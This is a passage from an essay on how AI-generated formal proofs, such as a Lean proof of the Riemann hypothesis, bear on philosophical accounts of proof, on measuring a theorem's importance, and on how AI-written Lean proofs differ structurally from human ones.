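Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that a proof need not be formalizable to have value. They don't claim to know of an accepted proof that nobody could formalize in any system, and they doubt that anyone could find one, since logicians can invent a new system for it. They first argue that no particular system sets the standard. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that elementary arithmetic is free of contradictions. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem meant that he had to use a principle from outside elementary arithmetic, but logicians valued his proof anyway. When Brouwer and his followers demanded that existence proofs construct the object, most mathematicians kept the methods that had given them good mathematics.

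They also observe that mathematicians almost never resolve a disagreement by formalizing the disputed argument. This was fair in the past, but it looks dated after November 2026, when mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis solely because of a formal proof.

Weatherall and Wolfson's most striking evidence comes from mistakes. Poincaré founded algebraic topology in 1895 with a paper so full of errors that he followed it with five supplements. One false claim led him to the Poincaré conjecture. They count three Fields Medals for work that grew out of this conjecture, plus a fourth medal and a million-dollar prize, both of which Perelman declined.

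In 1938 Lev Pontrjagin counted the essentially different ways to wrap a sphere of high dimension around one whose dimension is two lower, and found one when there are two. His mistake led to a method for turning such questions into questions about surfaces and their higher-dimensional analogues, and to a problem that occupied mathematicians into the 2020s. Solomon Lefschetz's work on shapes defined by polynomial equations contained so many errors that colleagues joked he "never stated a false theorem nor gave a correct proof", but W. V. D. Hodge built an important theory on it.

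Gottlob Frege made a different kind of mistake, in one of his axioms. He had tried to derive arithmetic from logic in a formal system, and the last volume of his work was at the printer when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the system contained a contradiction. The system allows the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and this set is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Efforts to avoid the paradox produced modern set theory. The example is also a warning about formal proof, because checking Frege's derivations against his own rules would not have revealed the faulty axiom.

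Weatherall and Wolfson accept the objection that mistaken arguments are not proofs at all, and they agree that only a correct argument can finally justify a theorem. But they think the value of proof lies in the whole activity of finding, testing and repairing arguments, to which mistakes contribute. The examples support this view, but also show how much the activity depends on correctness. Poincaré's false claim became fruitful when he found a counterexample to it. Severi made a false claim about surfaces with 52 nodes and would not admit its flaws, and that claim did far less good.

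### Whether logic sets the standard

Weatherall and Wolfson regard logic as a mathematical theory of how mathematicians reason, and they compare it with theories in physics. Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, so physicists looked for a better theory. Similarly, if mathematicians came to accept a proof that fitted no known formal system, Weatherall and Wolfson think logicians would be excited and start work on a new system. In one modern approach to geometry, for instance, ordinary logic leads to contradictions, so people use a logic without the rule that every statement is either true or false.

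The comparison works less well for everyday cases, because authors change their proofs when Lean rejects a step, while Mercury doesn't change its orbit when an astronomer reports a discrepancy. Weatherall and Wolfson's second comparison allows for this. An engineer may use a mathematical model to find weak points in the design of a bridge, although the model isn't what makes the bridge stand. But the engineer can also inspect and test the bridge itself, whereas in November mathematicians had only the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis and no informal proof to inspect.

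The Riemann proof also raises a problem for Weatherall and Wolfson's account of justification. They hold that mathematicians become justified in believing a theorem through a long process of looking for counterexamples, trying out techniques and finding connections with other results. Nobody outside Anthropic had put Alpöge's argument through such a process before the community declared full confidence in it. Weatherall and Wolfson could reply that the process took place earlier, when people designed Lean's rules and Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and tested them on familiar mathematics. This reply seems right, but it means that people can be justified in believing a theorem whose proof nobody has understood.

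### One proof with many formal versions

The Standard View ties the correctness of an informal proof to a formal one. Fenner Tanswell objected in 2015 that people can usually formalize an informal proof in many ways and in different systems, so it cannot simply be a sign that one particular formal proof exists. Avigad does not see this as a problem. He thinks having many formal versions helps explain why informal proofs are reliable, since a reader only has to be right that at least one exists.

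In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) ask how a formal proof must be related to the prose it is supposed to confirm. As with ChatGPT's Lean version of the faulty polynomial proof, a correct formal proof of the same theorem is not enough. It also has to follow the steps of the informal one, and they find that philosophers have mostly left this idea unexamined. Their example is a version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime:

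1. Suppose that N is the largest prime.
2. Multiply all the whole numbers up to N and add 1. Call the result M.
3. No number from 2 to N divides M.
4. Therefore M is prime.
5. M is larger than N, which contradicts the first step.

DeDeo and Duede count step 4 as a mistake. If N is 5, for example, M is 121. None of the numbers from 2 to 5 divides 121, but it is 11 × 11. Lean's library contains a correct proof of Euclid's theorem, but that proof does not fix this argument.

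A charitable reader could still defend step 4. Step 1 assumes there are no primes above N, so no prime smaller than M divides M, and any number with that property is prime. Step 4 is therefore false as a general rule but valid under that assumption, and the prose does not show which the author meant. Tanswell's objection is more serious than Avigad allows, because one formal version of this proof fails and another succeeds.

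People who formalize by hand can usually deal with this problem because they work from the text. DeDeo and Duede compare a paper of about 13,000 words and seventeen theorems, lemmas and similar statements with its Lean version, which has at least 910 declarations. A reader can use these intermediate statements to judge whether the formal proof follows the paper's argument. This isn't possible for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge had published no informal proof to compare with the code. The Standard View is a thesis about informal proofs, so it doesn't explain what is missing when there isn't one.

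### Convincing an expert by the steps alone

Kenny Easwaran's requirement that proofs be "transferable" applies to a correct proof that nobody understands. He proposed in 2009 that a relevant expert must become convinced of the conclusion "just by consideration of each of the steps in the proof". This explains why mathematicians don't accept some arguments that leave almost no room for doubt. One example is a variant of Miller's primality test that uses random bases. A composite number passes with at most a quarter of the bases, so it has less than one chance in 10³⁰ of passing 50 times in a row, which makes the test more reliable than any referee. But someone who reads the calculation has to take the author's word that the bases were random, because the author could have picked 50 that the number was sure to pass. If the author tries every base up to Bach's limit, the reader doesn't need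 to trust anyone about how the bases were chosen.

The Riemann code meets part of Easwaran's requirement, because readers can run the checkers themselves instead of taking Alpöge's or Claude's word. But no expert has been convinced by considering the steps, and nobody could consider all of them in a lifetime.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede regard this second part as essential. They argue that proofs have been able to justify mathematical beliefs because people could understand and share them. Readers of a proof do not have to rely on testimony, since in principle anyone can check it alone. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that many people see formal proofs as the ideal, but think the flood of AI-generated ones may lead mathematicians to "rethink what they really want from proofs". According to the magazine's summary of their essay, a proof must be shareable,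 intelligible and insightful, and the AI "proofs" are none of these. By that definition, the Riemann hypothesis still has no proof.

Their point about testimony does not establish this, because people who run the checkers themselves aren't taking anyone's word for the theorem. Duede himself had argued, in earlier work with Davey, that a transparent checker can give people mathematical knowledge. The two positions are compatible if people can know that a theorem is true without having a proof of it in the full sense. But a defender of the formal view can accept that and keep using "proof" in Hilbert's sense.

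It is also too early to say that nobody will ever be able to share the Riemann argument. Yu and Jia think it plausible that AI systems are producing proofs that nobody can shorten much, but Alpöge expects that this one can be shortened. He first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this number a joke. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and he bet that most of them were unnecessary.

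### What remains in dispute

Some of the dispute goes away once people separate two uses of a proof. Goldreich, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, points out in *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* that a proof can convince people that a claim is true and can also help them understand it. Sometimes they only want to be convinced. They can use the fact that √5 is about 2.2360679775, for example, without understanding why. Goldreich thinks critics of the four color proof have confused the two uses, and he quotes one who said, "I believe in a proof if I understand it, if it's clear." He doubts that anyone lives by this rule, since most mathematicians use many results they don't really understand in their research.

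He thinks a critic could fairly call the four color proof uninteresting because it teaches people nothing beyond the truth of the theorem. This complaint would apply equally to an unreadable proof by a person. A critic could also say that the program might not do what its authors intended, the doubt that Gonthier removed.

The Standard View can survive most of Weatherall and Wolfson's criticism because it concerns what makes a proof correct, while they mainly ask what makes a proof valuable. They concede that some versions of the view may be compatible with everything they argue, though they think such versions would explain little about how mathematics works. They also cite Burgess and De Toffoli, who argued in 2022 that many disputes between defenders and critics of the view are merely about terminology.

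The classification of finite simple groups, which most mathematicians also take on trust, is a less helpful comparison for the Riemann proof. Someone who wants to adapt an argument from the classification can ask an expert, but in November the Riemann proof had no experts. The lack of an expert matters a great deal to someone who hopes to apply the proof's method to another problem, though not to someone who only wants to use the hypothesis.

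People who agree to call Alpöge's code a correct formal proof, and agree that nobody understands it yet, can still disagree about how much mathematics has gained. The disagreement is clearest when a proof may never be explained. In 2016 a computer settled whether one can color the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same color. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. According to Yu and Jia, the proof takes up about 200 terabytes, and checking it takes two days on a computing cluster. There may be no explanation of why the coloring first fails at 7,825 that is much shorter than the proof's list of cases.

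On the formal view, this question is settled, and there is nothing wrong with the answer. On the understanding view, people have learned a fact but hardly any mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson hold the stronger view that even a readable, correct AI proof has no value until it stimulates people to do something with it. If someone manages to explain the Riemann proof in ten years' time, they will have improved the presentation of a result from 2026 on the formal view, but done the larger part of the work on the understanding view.

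## Whether the importance of a theorem can be measured

Judging how much mathematics people have gained from a proof requires judging how much the theorem matters. Formal rules don't distinguish a theorem that will change a whole subject from a trivial one such as q → (p → p). AI companies now attempt open problems by the thousand, so a rule for ranking those problems by importance would be useful.

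### Twenty-two million questions of equal standing

In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) answered every question of one kind without ranking them first. They studied operations that combine two things into one, as addition does, and wrote such an operation as x ◇ y. A law is an equation that holds for all values, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, they asked whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

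Some answers take only a line. The law x ◇ x = y ◇ z implies the "constant law", x ◇ y = z ◇ w, because it makes every product equal to x ◇ x. Showing that one law does *not* imply another requires an example that obeys the first but not the second. For instance, averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. Averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 4 gives 2, but averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

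The project began in September 2024, and by 14 April 2025 volunteers had answered every question and proved every answer in Lean. 8,178,279 implications are true, including the trivial ones from a law to itself, and only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The others followed by chaining implications or by reversing the order of the operation, so each direct proof settled about 770 implications on average. Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed logical methods, very quickly found a sufficient set of direct proofs.

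The 13.9 million false implications were harder. Computers refuted many of them by trying small multiplication tables, or operations of the form ax + by. All the general methods failed on about two dozen, which needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several months to refute, and its Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines.

The finished map shows patterns that no single implication could. The laws fall into 1,415 groups of equivalent laws. The largest has 1,496 laws, nearly a third of the total, all equivalent to x = y, which holds only in a set with one element. Considering only finite sets changes whether one law implies another for about 820 of the 22 million pairs. The participants also discovered new structures. One generalizes an object that Donald Knuth had studied, whose finite examples always have n² elements. The examples of the new structure all seem to have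 n² or 2n² elements, but nobody has proved this.

This is about the best case for proving everything within a limited area, because the list was finite, most of the questions were easy to settle, and each answer helped with others. But the project grew out of a question on a mathematics forum about which laws lie between the associative law and the constant law, and people's interests also determined which laws the participants discussed afterwards. Most of the laws have a number and no name, but participants discussed number 543, x = y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ z))), because Alfred Tarski had shown that it characterizes subtraction.

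The work this method requires also grows quickly. Another 57,882 laws use the operation five times, which would make more than three billion pairs. For these laws, Bolan and colleagues report only partial progress on a single question, whether a law is equivalent to x = y.

### Poincaré, Hardy and Tao on what matters

Poincaré believed that mathematical discovery consists mainly of choosing. In *Science and Method* (1908) he wrote that anyone can combine mathematical ideas in new ways, but most of the combinations are of no interest. The most fruitful ones reveal a connection between facts that people already knew but had wrongly thought unrelated. He believed that mathematicians make much of this choice unconsciously, through a sense of elegance. He admitted that this sense can mislead, because when one of his sudden ideas turned out to be false, it would usually have been elegant if true.

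G. H. Hardy, the leading English mathematician of his day, gave a more detailed account in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He called a theorem "serious" if it connects significant ideas, which he thought have generality and depth. A general idea appears in many other arguments. A deep idea lies under several layers of other ideas, as irrational numbers lie under whole numbers. As an example of a theorem that is not serious, he noted that 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089) are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals, leaving aside palindromes and numbers ending in zero. This is mildly surprising, but it doesn't connect significant ideas.

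Hardy considered beauty the true test of mathematics. But he also spent years working out proofs for claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had reached by intuition, as Gangloff (2026) points out in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*.

Terence Tao's 2007 essay *What is good mathematics?* lists more than twenty things the phrase can mean, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, unifying a field, explaining something well and being useful outside mathematics. He warned that a field can decline if it pursues only one of them. His main example is Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of every length, such as 5, 8, 11, 14, 17. The theorem became important, despite looking like a curiosity, because mathematicians found several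 very different proofs, using combinatorics, dynamical systems and Fourier analysis, and then tried to work out what the proofs had in common.

The same theorem can rate differently under the three accounts. The four color theorem completely solved a famous problem, which counts for a lot on Tao's list. It rates lower by Hardy's standard, because few other theorems depend on it, and by Poincaré's, because the computer proof revealed no unexpected connection. Hardy also gave little weight to practical usefulness, which is one of Tao's criteria.

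They also differ about when a theorem's importance can be judged. Mathematicians can look for depth in a theorem as soon as it has a proof, but when Endre Szemerédi published the proof of his theorem in 1975, nobody could have known how much would come from comparing it with later proofs. A measure based only on the theorem's statement would have left out most of what made it important.

### Programs that score ideas

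Computer scientists have been trying to program a sense of importance for fifty years. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford, completed AM, a program that invented concepts and made conjectures but did not prove anything. It started with about a hundred basic concepts, such as sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for modifying and examining them. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and always did the one with the highest priority. It calculated the priority from the ratings R₁, R₂ and so on of the reasons for doing the task:

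priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

AM rescaled the square root to keep it within a fixed range. A is the worth of the type of action, F is the worth of the part of the concept that needs work, and C is the worth of the concept itself. A second good reason raised a task's priority but did not double it.

Lenat's program AM started with sets, reached counting, multiplication and prime numbers, and rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture. After that it found little of interest. Critics suspected that many of its successes were Lenat's, because he had written the rules and could tell the program which concepts to pursue. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed the successes to the way AM represented concepts, as short programs in the language Lisp. A small change to such a program often gives another meaningful piece of elementary mathematics, but they argued that this advantage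 faded as the concepts became more complicated.

In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti, a program that looked for inequalities between quantities that describe networks. Under his rule, the program kept an inequality only if it held for every network in the program's memory and, for at least one of them, gave a better bound than all the inequalities already kept. The table illustrates the rule with invented numbers for three networks. The bounds are upper bounds, so lower numbers are better as long as they are not below the true value.

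| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Bound already kept | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Candidate A | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Candidate B | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Both candidates are correct for all three networks. Graffiti would keep A because it improves the bound for Network 1 from 4 to 3, and drop B because it improves nothing. Fajtlowicz circulated the surviving conjectures, and many mathematicians wrote papers about them. In 1988, for example, Fan Chung proved that the average distance between points in a connected network is never more than the size of the largest group of points with no direct links between them. Graffiti's rule worked well because it filters out statements that add no information, but it does not measure whether anybody needs the bound.

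Simon Colton's program HR, named after Hardy and Ramanujan, scored each concept by a weighted sum of several measures. These included parsimony (how compactly the concept can be described), applicability (how many of the known examples it covers) and novelty (how unusual its way of sorting the examples is). The user could choose the weights, so a person still decided part of what counted as important.

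In the late 1990s HR invented "refactorable" numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. Its number of divisors must be odd because it divides an odd number, and only squares have an odd number of divisors, because the divisors of any other number come in pairs. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990. This suggests that HR's scores can pick out concepts that people also notice, although Hardy might have considered refactorable numbers as unimportant as his example of 8712.

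More recently, in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), George Tsoukalas and colleagues used a language model to write the scoring rules as small programs. An evolutionary search kept the rules that helped an exploring system rediscover more of elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields. These rules did better than ones written by hand. However, the search rewarded agreement with textbooks, so the result shows that a rule can lead back to mathematics people already value, but not that it would identify something valuable and new.

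Gangloff raises a more basic problem. He accepts that a program could propose formal concepts and score each by how many theorems follow from it, but he calls this "the easy part". Before Turing could define computable functions in 1936, he had to see that mathematics could study a clerk following a rulebook. Gangloff argues that systems searching for a better set or sequence are told in advance what kind of object to look for. He admits that his account of what current AI systems can't do is a conjecture, and he made it in August 2026, before that autumn's results.

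### Human mathematics as the part that compresses

A newer proposal ties importance to how mathematicians build definitions on top of one another. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that the mathematics people discover and value is the small part of formal mathematics that nested definitions can greatly shorten. Michael Freedman, one of the four authors, won the Fields Medal in 1986 for his work on four-dimensional spaces.

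Their model is the ordinary way of writing numbers. Someone who could only make strokes would need a million of them to write a million. If we define ten as ten ones, a hundred as ten tens, and so on, we can reach a million in six definitions, each referring to only ten things. This works because only the number of strokes matters.

Abbreviation doesn't work for strings of letters in which the order matters. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n in a two-letter alphabet, so even a long list of abbreviations covers only a tiny share of them. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of abbreviations grows only moderately with length, they cannot shorten all strings by more than a constant factor. They argue that much of formal mathematics is like this. For example, computer scientists believe that proving that a typical large unsatisfiable logical formula can never be true requires going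 through an enormous number of cases. If so, no choice of definitions would make the proof short.

To test the idea, they measured two lengths for each of about 460,000 entries in a copy of Mathlib from October 2025. The "wrapped" length is the number of tokens in the entry's Lean text, and the "unwrapped" length is the number of basic symbols left once every name is fully expanded into its definition. The median wrapped length is about 50 to 120 tokens, however many layers of definitions lie underneath. The unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer, and one entry in algebraic geometry reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Both findings match what happens with place notation.

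Aksenov and colleagues then propose two scores that an AI system could use to find its way around formal mathematics:

T₀ = unwrapped length of the entry ÷ wrapped length of the entry

I₀ = wrapped length of the proof ÷ wrapped length of the statement

T₀, or "taste", is high where definitions save a lot of writing. I₀, or "interest", is high for theorems with short statements and long proofs, such as Fermat's Last Theorem.

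Neither score measures whether a result is useful elsewhere, so a third score, I₁, is based on PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. It models a reader who moves around the library at random. With probability α, the reader follows a reference from the current entry to something it depends on. If a theorem cites one lemma twice and one definition once, the lemma is twice as likely as the definition to come next. With probability 1 − α, the reader instead jumps to a random entry, chosen in proportion to a mixture of T₀ and I₀. An entry's I₁ score is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. A plain lemma can therefore score well if many high-scoring theorems depend on it.

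Cases where the first two scores fail are easy to find. One Mathlib entry states that zero is infinitesimal, only a special case of a more general result. It takes 8 tokens to write and unwraps to 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols, so its T₀ is about 4.5 × 10³⁰. However, Aksenov and colleagues intend T₀ mainly as an average over a region of mathematics, and warn that it could favor abstraction for its own sake.

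They give a counterexample to I₀ themselves. Consider the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. If we pick an unimaginably large k that has a short description, the theorem is short to state, but its proof within the system must have a length of at least roughly √k. Such theorems have enormous I₀ scores, and there is one for every k, but few people would care about any particular one. The 2016 result about coloring whole numbers would be another counterexample if someone had to write out all its cases.

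The Mathlib data fit the theory, but similar data would probably come from any library where new entries are built from old ones, including a large collection of software. To show that compression separates the mathematics people value from the rest, one would have to compare Mathlib with formal mathematics that nobody selected. The Equational Theories Project could supply some, since it contains millions of true implications included only because they were on the project's list.

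In a companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) recommend that AI agents look for compressible areas, noting that even an agent a billion times faster than a person could not deal with proofs of 10¹⁰⁰ steps. This is a good reason to believe that any mathematics worth having will be compressible, but plenty of worthless mathematics is compressible too. For example, nobody wants a list of products of 100-digit numbers, though place notation lets us verify each one quickly.

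### Ranking the October results

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gave people hundreds of new theorems to rank at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 722 papers in the release concerned 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had attempted. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

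As an indication of the problems' importance, Leech and colleagues noted that 90 of them were among the top 500 open problems on the website ProofAtlas. AI models produced this ranking too. According to ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compare problems two at a time, and a statistical model combines the comparisons into a list. The criteria include a problem's centrality to its field, influence on other fields, fame, and practical uses. ProofAtlas states that the list is not an expert consensus.

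The list reflects ordinary fame as well as Poincaré's connections between fields, and the language models that judged the problems were trained on a great deal of text about famous ones. Some of the judges were OpenAI's models, though nothing suggests that this helped the company. Even if OpenAI tried all 500 problems, it got results on 18 percent of them, about twice its overall rate of 9 percent. Perhaps the company spent more effort on famous problems, or perhaps a problem's importance is a poor predictor of how hard it is for an AI system.

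Leech and colleagues considered each result's significance, originality, practical use and influence on later work separately, rather than giving it a single score. These assessments could differ widely for the same theorem. One paper reported a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, when previously nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width, however thin. Leech and colleagues called its significance unprecedented if true, because many other results would no longer depend on an unproved assumption. But they also quoted the opinion that there was "nothing much" original in the method, which combines two existing techniques, and they saw no practical use for the result.

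Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis made this theorem a special case of a stronger one. On the formal view, the earlier theorem now adds nothing. It may still be very valuable on the understanding view, because number theorists can read its 199-page proof, while in November nobody could explain the proof of the stronger theorem.

Some of the first reactions from mathematicians were about ideas that a ranking of problems would miss. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer described a trick he had used several times to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He found the same trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, "could not be farther apart". Poincaré would probably have been more interested in this connection between the problems than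 in either answer.

The Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought this was absurd, and imagined Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also wrote that people would find new uses for the ideas in the papers if and when they understood them, and he had no doubt that there would be many.

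### Counting mentions

A simpler way to measure importance is to count how often mathematicians mention a problem. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by the number of papers that mention them. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

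An older estimate of the normal pace is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* looked at conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that about half were resolved within 100 years, with the rest following the same pattern. At that rate, people would solve about one of 100 open problems every 18 months. AI Impacts warned that its list was probably biased because it includes only conjectures that people still remember, but no plausible bias would explain the difference between that rate and 32 problems in six months.

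The count is also evidence against the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share at 21 percent for OpenAI's October release.

Anyone can repeat a mention count, and it combines the judgments of thousands of authors who mostly weren't thinking about AI. It also partly reflects how useful a conjecture is for proving other results, because papers that prove something assuming the Riemann hypothesis have to mention it. But a paper that depends on a conjecture counts the same as one that brings it up in the introduction to attract readers. Counts are also biased toward old problems and large fields, and a question without a standard name is hard to count at all. They miss questions nobody has asked yet, such as, in 1820,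 the questions about groups of symmetries that Galois would soon make central to algebra.

Anyone who makes such a count must also decide what it means for a problem to be resolved. OpenAI settled the official Navier–Stokes problem, for example, but most papers that mention it are probably about fluids with no outside force. The count depends only on whether a problem is resolved, so a proof that opens a new field adds as much as one that nobody can use.

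Tao would even question whether a high count is good news. Tao (2026) argued that AI is using up a stock of fruitful problems that mathematicians can't easily replace. They can always invent more questions, such as asking for a very distant digit of pi, but most possible questions are too easy, too hard or too isolated to teach anybody much. On this view, solving the 32 problems added to knowledge but also left fewer things worth working on. The loss is smaller if the solutions suggest good new questions.

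Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, was more hopeful about clearing away old problems. He runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he hoped that modern methods would dispose of the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, though some of the solutions were years old.

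Bloom relied on his own judgment instead of waiting for the core to appear. For the test described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, he selected 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, based on how interesting and difficult he thought they were. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and four other AI models solved none. The significance ratings in the research group Epoch AI's broader collection of open problems also come from mathematicians' opinions, according to its *About FrontierMath*.

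Bloom's judgment was necessary because problems that remain unsolved may be hard without being interesting. The Equational Theories Project left one question about finite sets unanswered (apart from its mirror image), namely whether law 677 implies law 255. Nearly every method the volunteers developed failed on it, but so far the main reason to consider it important is that it was the last one left.

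### How to tell whether a measure works

Most measures will put some famous theorems near the top, but this is weak evidence that they measure importance, because their designers had famous theorems in mind. A better test would be whether a measure predicts which results people later find useful. Someone could calculate Aksenov and colleagues' scores for the October 2025 copy of Mathlib and check whether they predict which entries later contributors used most. The scores would have to predict this better than a count of how often people were already using each entry.

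Another test would compare the scores with experts' opinions, which Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge nobody has yet done systematically. Mathematicians could look at pairs of unfamiliar theorems and say which they would rather have, without knowing how the measure ranked them. The test should also record how often the mathematicians agreed with each other. If a geometer and an algebraist disagreed about most pairs, no measure could match them both, which would support Tao's view that good mathematics has no single scale.

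A measure would also have to keep working after AI systems started to aim for high scores. Gangloff quotes a warning from Tao's 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI is particularly vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people make it a target. I₀ could fail in this way, since a program could endlessly produce theorems about very large k. Researchers could test for this by letting an agent pursue the highest scores it can find, then asking mathematicians whether any of the results are worth reading.

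Later use of a theorem may be the best evidence of its importance, but AI makes this evidence harder to interpret. Four other papers in the October release cite the theorem about zeros above 7/8, and the same AI model wrote all five. If AI systems go on writing papers that cite each other, a theorem could look fruitful before any person has used it. Someone who wants to settle as many questions as possible has no reason to leave out these citations, but someone who wants people to understand mathematics would count a citation only if a person had learned something from the theorem.

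## How AI proofs differ from human ones, and what people learn from them

How much a person can learn from a theorem depends partly on the form of its proof. McBurnett reports that Tao considers AI's record in explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 tried to measure such differences.

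### Intermediate claims in Lean proofs

Aryal compared AI-written Lean proofs with those in Mathlib. The main sample was 96 projects chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's mathematics library. These 96 contained about 36,000 theorems, which was about as many as a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory could handle.

The comparison concerns the intermediate claims that authors state on the way to a theorem. This small example, adapted from one of Aryal's, proves that if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z + 1:

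```
theorem small (x y z : ℕ) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz
```

The second line proves the claim x ≤ z and names it `hxz`, and the third line uses it. An author could also leave out the name and insert the proof of the claim directly:

```
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hxy hyz)
```

This version is smaller because naming a claim takes up space and the proof needs this one only once. Naming saves space when a proof needs the same claim repeatedly. For example, a proof that uses a 10-step argument three times and has two other steps is 32 steps long when written out in full. If the author proves the claim once and then refers to it, the proof has 16 steps: 10 for the argument, one for the name, three for the references and the two others.

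Aryal's first measure is the share of proofs that would get smaller if someone removed all their intermediate claims in this way. The second is "realized compression". Aryal's software expands each proof fully, looks for repeated pieces, and works out how much space an author could save by naming every piece worth naming. It then calculates how much of this saving the author's own claims achieve. The saving is measured in bits, and saving one bit means halving the proof. In the example, an author who names the 10-step argument realizes the whole bit, while one who writes it out three times realizes nothing. A library of these two proofs would have a realized share of 50 percent.

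The table gives the results for proofs of at least ten steps. The human research projects are two large formalizations that people wrote to prove particular theorems. Math Inc.'s agent Gauss wrote the sphere-packing code.

| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI | Sphere packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% | 54% |
| Proofs that are larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% |
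| Realized share of available compression | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% |
| The same, for proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% |

The second row mostly reflects the first. In every column, intermediate claims enlarge most of the proofs that contain them, including about three quarters of such proofs in Mathlib and 85 percent in OpenAI's library. OpenAI's models differ mainly in stating intermediate claims much more often.

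The last row, which excludes automation, is the fairest comparison of compression. Lean has commands such as `omega`, which settles questions of whole-number arithmetic automatically and writes a long, repetitive justification into the proof. Authors cannot name pieces inside that justification, and OpenAI's models call such commands in 21 percent of their proofs, against 4 percent in Mathlib. Without automation, the gap is smaller but still present. The human research projects then come close to Mathlib, so careful polishing by Mathlib's reviewers cannot by itself explain the gap.

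However, naming every repeated piece would shorten the expanded OpenAI proofs by only about 8 percent on average, and Mathlib's by about 3 percent. Only about one in a hundred OpenAI proofs could be halved in length this way.

Several of Aryal's first impressions were wrong. OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's, but mostly because they use more automation. They also seemed to save more through the claims their authors had stated, but this difference disappeared in proofs without automation. In data from 67 projects, OpenAI appeared to save more space than Mathlib by reusing lemmas within a project, but with 94 projects the difference was no longer statistically significant. Comparing the source text was also misleading, because three quarters of the difference came from names.

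Claude Code wrote the software for the study, so Aryal checked that the measurements obeyed theorems about proofs. One test failed for more than half of the Mathlib proofs it applied to, which exposed two bugs. The study is also limited because its human research projects come from only two teams. More importantly, the software counts two pieces as the same only if they are identical. It therefore misses the saving when mathematicians prove a general lemma once and apply it to different cases, as they usually do. That saving probably matters more to readers than the reuse of identical pieces.

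### Euclid's propositions, proved again

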